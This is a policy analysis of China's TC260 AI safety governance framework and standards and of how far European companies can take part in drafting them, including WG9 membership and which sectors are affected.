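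A year later, the Chamber again had too little time to respond to a new version of the Framework. TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, and the Chamber published its next Position Paper on 17 September. According to the summary in EURObiz (2025), the paper asked China to advance its digital transition "in an inclusive way", but its complaint was about localisation. It said that procurement tenders favoured local products and that guidelines on "autonomous and controllable" technology pushed both Chinese and foreign companies to avoid foreign suppliers. The summary does not mention TC260, committee seats or AI standards. The paper's individual chapters may mention them, as may the 2026/2027 edition, which was the first with time to respond to version 2.0.

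Eskelund came a little closer to the subject in a speech on AI at the World Intelligence Expo in Tianjin on 28 May 2026. According to EURObiz (2026), he said that AI offered both the EU and China great potential, but that neither should overlook its dangers, and that they needed robust, open common rules. In that account, he was calling for cooperation in general, and it would be a stretch to cite the speech as a complaint about TC260.

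### The Framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is guidance for everyone who develops, sells or uses AI. Its four starting principles are to leave room for innovation while keeping AI safe, to adjust controls quickly as risks change, to combine technical and managerial measures, and to cooperate internationally.

It then lists 26 risks. Half are inherent in the technology and come from models, data or systems. They include outputs that nobody can explain, poisoned training data, and foreign export restrictions that cut off chip supplies. The other half arise when people use AI, and TC260 sorts them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. These range from automated cyberattacks to AI that seeks power and tries to escape human control.

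A table at the end matches each risk with countermeasures. For harmful or poisoned training data, for example, developers should use accurate, varied data from lawful sources, filter out errors, and exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The matching governance measure is to better regulate data security and personal information. Separate guidelines cover developers, service providers, users in key sectors such as government, and the general public.

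Version 1.0 of the Framework names only TC260 as its author. Chinese national standards list their drafting organisations in a foreword, but the Framework has no such list, so outsiders can't tell from the text whether any foreign company helped write it.

CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response centre, led the work on version 2.0 with research institutes and companies. The new version added a third class of risk, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment, and a scheme for grading risks by severity. It also added a fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control.

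A complaint about agenda-setting applies to the Framework, but one about unequal votes does not, because the Framework is not a national standard and the national rules on committee votes do not cover it. The Framework contains plans that later appear as standards. It calls for classifying and grading AI systems, and TC260 now has a project to do that. It also calls for rules on labelling AI output, although TC260 was already working on a standard for that. SESEC expected new Chinese standards to follow the Framework's basic elements. For a company that opposed grading AI applications at all, the best time to object would have been before 2024, when there was no draft standard to comment on.

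That stage was partly open to outsiders. SESEC reported that by the time the Framework appeared, TC260 had held three rounds of public comment on a separate plan for its AI safety standards and was asking industry which standards were most urgent. Other bodies also help set the agenda. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), issued with the central cyberspace authorities and others, cover standards for both AI technology and its use in industry. A foreign company with a full seat on TC260 would still have had little control over that document.

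The Chamber could also quote the Framework to support its case. TC260 writes that it is necessary to "invite all stakeholders to refine the governance framework", and it wants companies to develop international AI safety standards together. Both passages make it harder to justify excluding foreign companies from drafting teams, though neither promises them a place.

### From voluntary text to working requirement

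TC260's basic security requirements for generative AI services show how a voluntary text can matter in practice. The legal duties come from the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, which cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures also set general duties, such as using lawful training data, but no thresholds for meeting them.

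In February 2024, TC260 issued a technical document, TC260-003, that sets out requirements for AI service providers. Under it, a provider should not collect training data from a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful. It should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers sampled in a manual check should be acceptable. Providers should also assess their service against these requirements and submit the assessment report when they file.

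Ignoring TC260-003 would not in itself break the law, but a provider that did so would have to persuade officials that its service was safe without using the test written for that purpose. Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, a law firm's review of late 2024, reports that national and local cyberspace administrations used algorithm filing, service registration and penalties to make generative AI providers comply.

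TC260 then turned the document into a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. This was the version that went through the national procedure, with public comment and a committee vote. By then, providers had spent months using the earlier text to prepare their filings. A foreign drafter in 2023 could have questioned the 5 per cent limit before anyone relied on it, but a foreign member who voted against the standard would have been objecting to an established practice.

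The standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory. Since 1 September 2025 it has set out how services must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Companies have less need to guess what officials will accept, but they can't choose another method if they dislike a requirement.

Committee votes also carry less weight for mandatory standards. Under China's Standardisation Law, the responsible government departments propose these standards and organise the drafting, consultation and technical review. The State Council, or a body it authorises, approves them.

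| Document | Status | Why companies follow it | Role of the committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Framework | Guidance | Later standards take up its plans | National voting rules do not apply |
| TC260-003 | Technical document | Providers use it for the assessment they file | National voting rules do not apply |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | It replaces TC260-003 as the basis for that assessment | Needed before SAC can approve the standard |
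| GB 45438-2025 | Mandatory standard | The law requires it | Government departments organise the review |

The Chamber's complaint about votes fits only GB/T 45654-2025 well. Its complaint about taking part in the drafting fits all four.

TC260 continues to issue guidance of this kind. In May 2026 it published TC260-005, ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications that cover biased algorithms, unfair pricing and the protection of children, among other topics. According to SESEC's *China Standardisation Newsletter* (2026), the guidelines create no new rules and TC260 will update them regularly. But in discussing GB/Z documents, a class of national technical guidance, SESEC warns foreign companies not to judge a Chinese document by its current status. GB/Z documents increasingly prepare the way for formal standards and may later become the basis for market access requirements.

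Outside AI, TC260 has moved quickly from guidance towards a standard. In March 2026 its secretariat released a draft practice guide on home camera security, and by 3 April one of its working groups had received a proposal for a national standard based on the guide.

### Who is in WG9

WG9 studies the state of AI security standards, proposes a system for them and writes them. When TC260 called for members on 20 March 2026, it required applicants to be legal persons registered in China, to accept TC260's charter and working group rules, and to do business in the field, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026). A European company therefore needs a Chinese subsidiary, as it does for a seat on the full committee. A representative office is not enough, because it is not a legal person in China.

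Foreign-invested enterprises did get in. WG9 first met during the Standards Week in Zhuhai, no more than two weeks after the call, and already had 89 member organisations. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) names five foreign-invested companies among them:

- Microsoft (China)
- Amazon Web Services Technology (Beijing)
- Dell (China)
- Siemens (China)
- Fujifilm Business Innovation (China)

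Five out of 89 is just under 6 per cent, but SESEC gives these names as examples, so the real share may be higher. Siemens is the only European company it names.

This is a much better start than the one the Chamber described in WG3, which had admitted two foreign-invested enterprises by 2023. It does not prove equal treatment, because the numbers of foreign applicants and refusals do not appear to be public. The short gap between the call and the first meeting probably also favoured companies that already knew TC260 well. Still, Siemens's involvement is evidence against the claim that TC260 shuts European companies out of its AI work.

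Over 350 people from more than 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards at the group's second plenary, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). That is more than twice WG9's membership in early April. Either the group grew very fast or it let non-members attend, and attending as an observer is worth less than attending as a member. With 16 proposals to discuss in two days, few attendees can have said much about any one of them.

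Membership gives a company a chance to influence the texts, but Chinese officials and researchers run the process. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs WG9. TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy director of CAC, according to SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). CAC handles generative AI filings, so one of the regulator's senior officials chairs the committee that writes the tests. This helps keep the standards in line with the regulations, but it also makes it harder for any company, Chinese or foreign, to win an argument against CAC.

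How much a new member could change depended on the project. Three texts on the agenda of the first meeting were already drafts for comment. They covered the grading of AI applications, the maturity of companies' AI security, and the protection of minors. Members could change more in the new proposals, which included standards for AI that writes code, for safe training data, and for detecting AI-generated content.

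One of WG9's two projects for mandatory standards covers AI services that imitate human companions or personalities. CAC published draft rules for these services in December 2025 and the final rules in April 2026, so WG9 has to revise its text to match. SESEC reports that the debate so far has been about over-reliance on AI, the deletion of what a service stores about its users, and the protection of children. WG9's leaders expect approval in April 2027. Foreign members can still argue about how to test for these problems, but CAC has already decided that the services need special rules.

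The other standard covers AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks for a user. CAC proposed it, and China Mobile, a state-owned operator, leads the drafting. The text deals with an agent's identity and permissions, human intervention in risky operations, activity logs and emergency shutdown. Some participants, whom SESEC does not identify, objected that the definition of an agent was unclear, that the technology was immature and that binding rules could hold back innovation. Their objections are at least evidence that people argue openly about CAC's proposals, which is relevant to the complaint that decisions are made elsewhere.

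### Which European companies are affected

Few European companies offer public chatbots in China, so the rules on generative AI services affect them less than they affect Alibaba or Baidu. The exceptions include consumer brands that add a generative assistant to a Chinese app. They would also have an interest in a proposal from WG8, TC260's data security group, on protecting AI users' personal information. SESEC reports that the proposal would let users opt out of having their data used for training in no more than four clicks, and would require that deleted data no longer appear in a system's answers.

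The standard on agents could reach further. It applies to agents that can use tools to act for the user, whether they run on phones, computers, wearable devices or in the cloud. An assistant that operates business or industrial software might well meet that definition, which would give a company like Siemens a good reason to be in WG9.

For carmakers, other groups in TC260 may matter more than WG9. SESEC's agenda lists a proposal in WG7 on the security of autonomous vehicle services and two in WG8 on automotive data, one of them about sending it abroad. Most vehicle standards come from a different committee, TC114. SESEC's *China Standardisation Newsletter* (2026) for March and April reports that TC114 is working intensively on automated driving and has started mandatory projects on parking assistance and vehicle data security.

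Another committee, TC28, which handles information technology, can also be responsible for standards on the AI inside cars. In May 2026 China published a series of GB/Z guidance documents for grading the intelligence of AI devices from L1 to L4, and TC28 manages the part on car cockpits. SESEC expects the grades to become the main benchmark for product intelligence in the Chinese market, so a low grade could reduce a European carmaker's sales even though the document is voluntary. TC28 also has a series on how AI agents connect to each other, and SAC plans to make the part on identity codes mandatory after trials.

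Medical device makers have to keep track of a new national working group under the National Medical Products Administration. SAC's parent body approved the group on 6 May 2026 to write standards for AI-enabled devices, medical robots and brain-computer interfaces.

Many other European manufacturers use AI only in their own Chinese factories, for example to predict when a machine will fail or to spot defects. The Interim Measures do not cover generative AI that a company keeps for internal use. Gianluca Giorgi, a member of the Chamber's board, wrote about such factories in the 2025 issue of EURObiz. He described old habits, a lack of skills and badly organised data as obstacles. He did not mention Chinese AI standards, which is weak evidence that they were not plant managers' main concern.

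For most European companies, then, the Chamber's request for fair access to every technical committee is more useful than a complaint aimed at TC260 would be. But companies also need enough staff to use that access. A carmaker that wanted a say in all the standards for an AI-equipped car would need people in TC260, TC28 and TC114 at once, and a smaller supplier with one standards expert in China could not manage that even if all three committees welcomed it.
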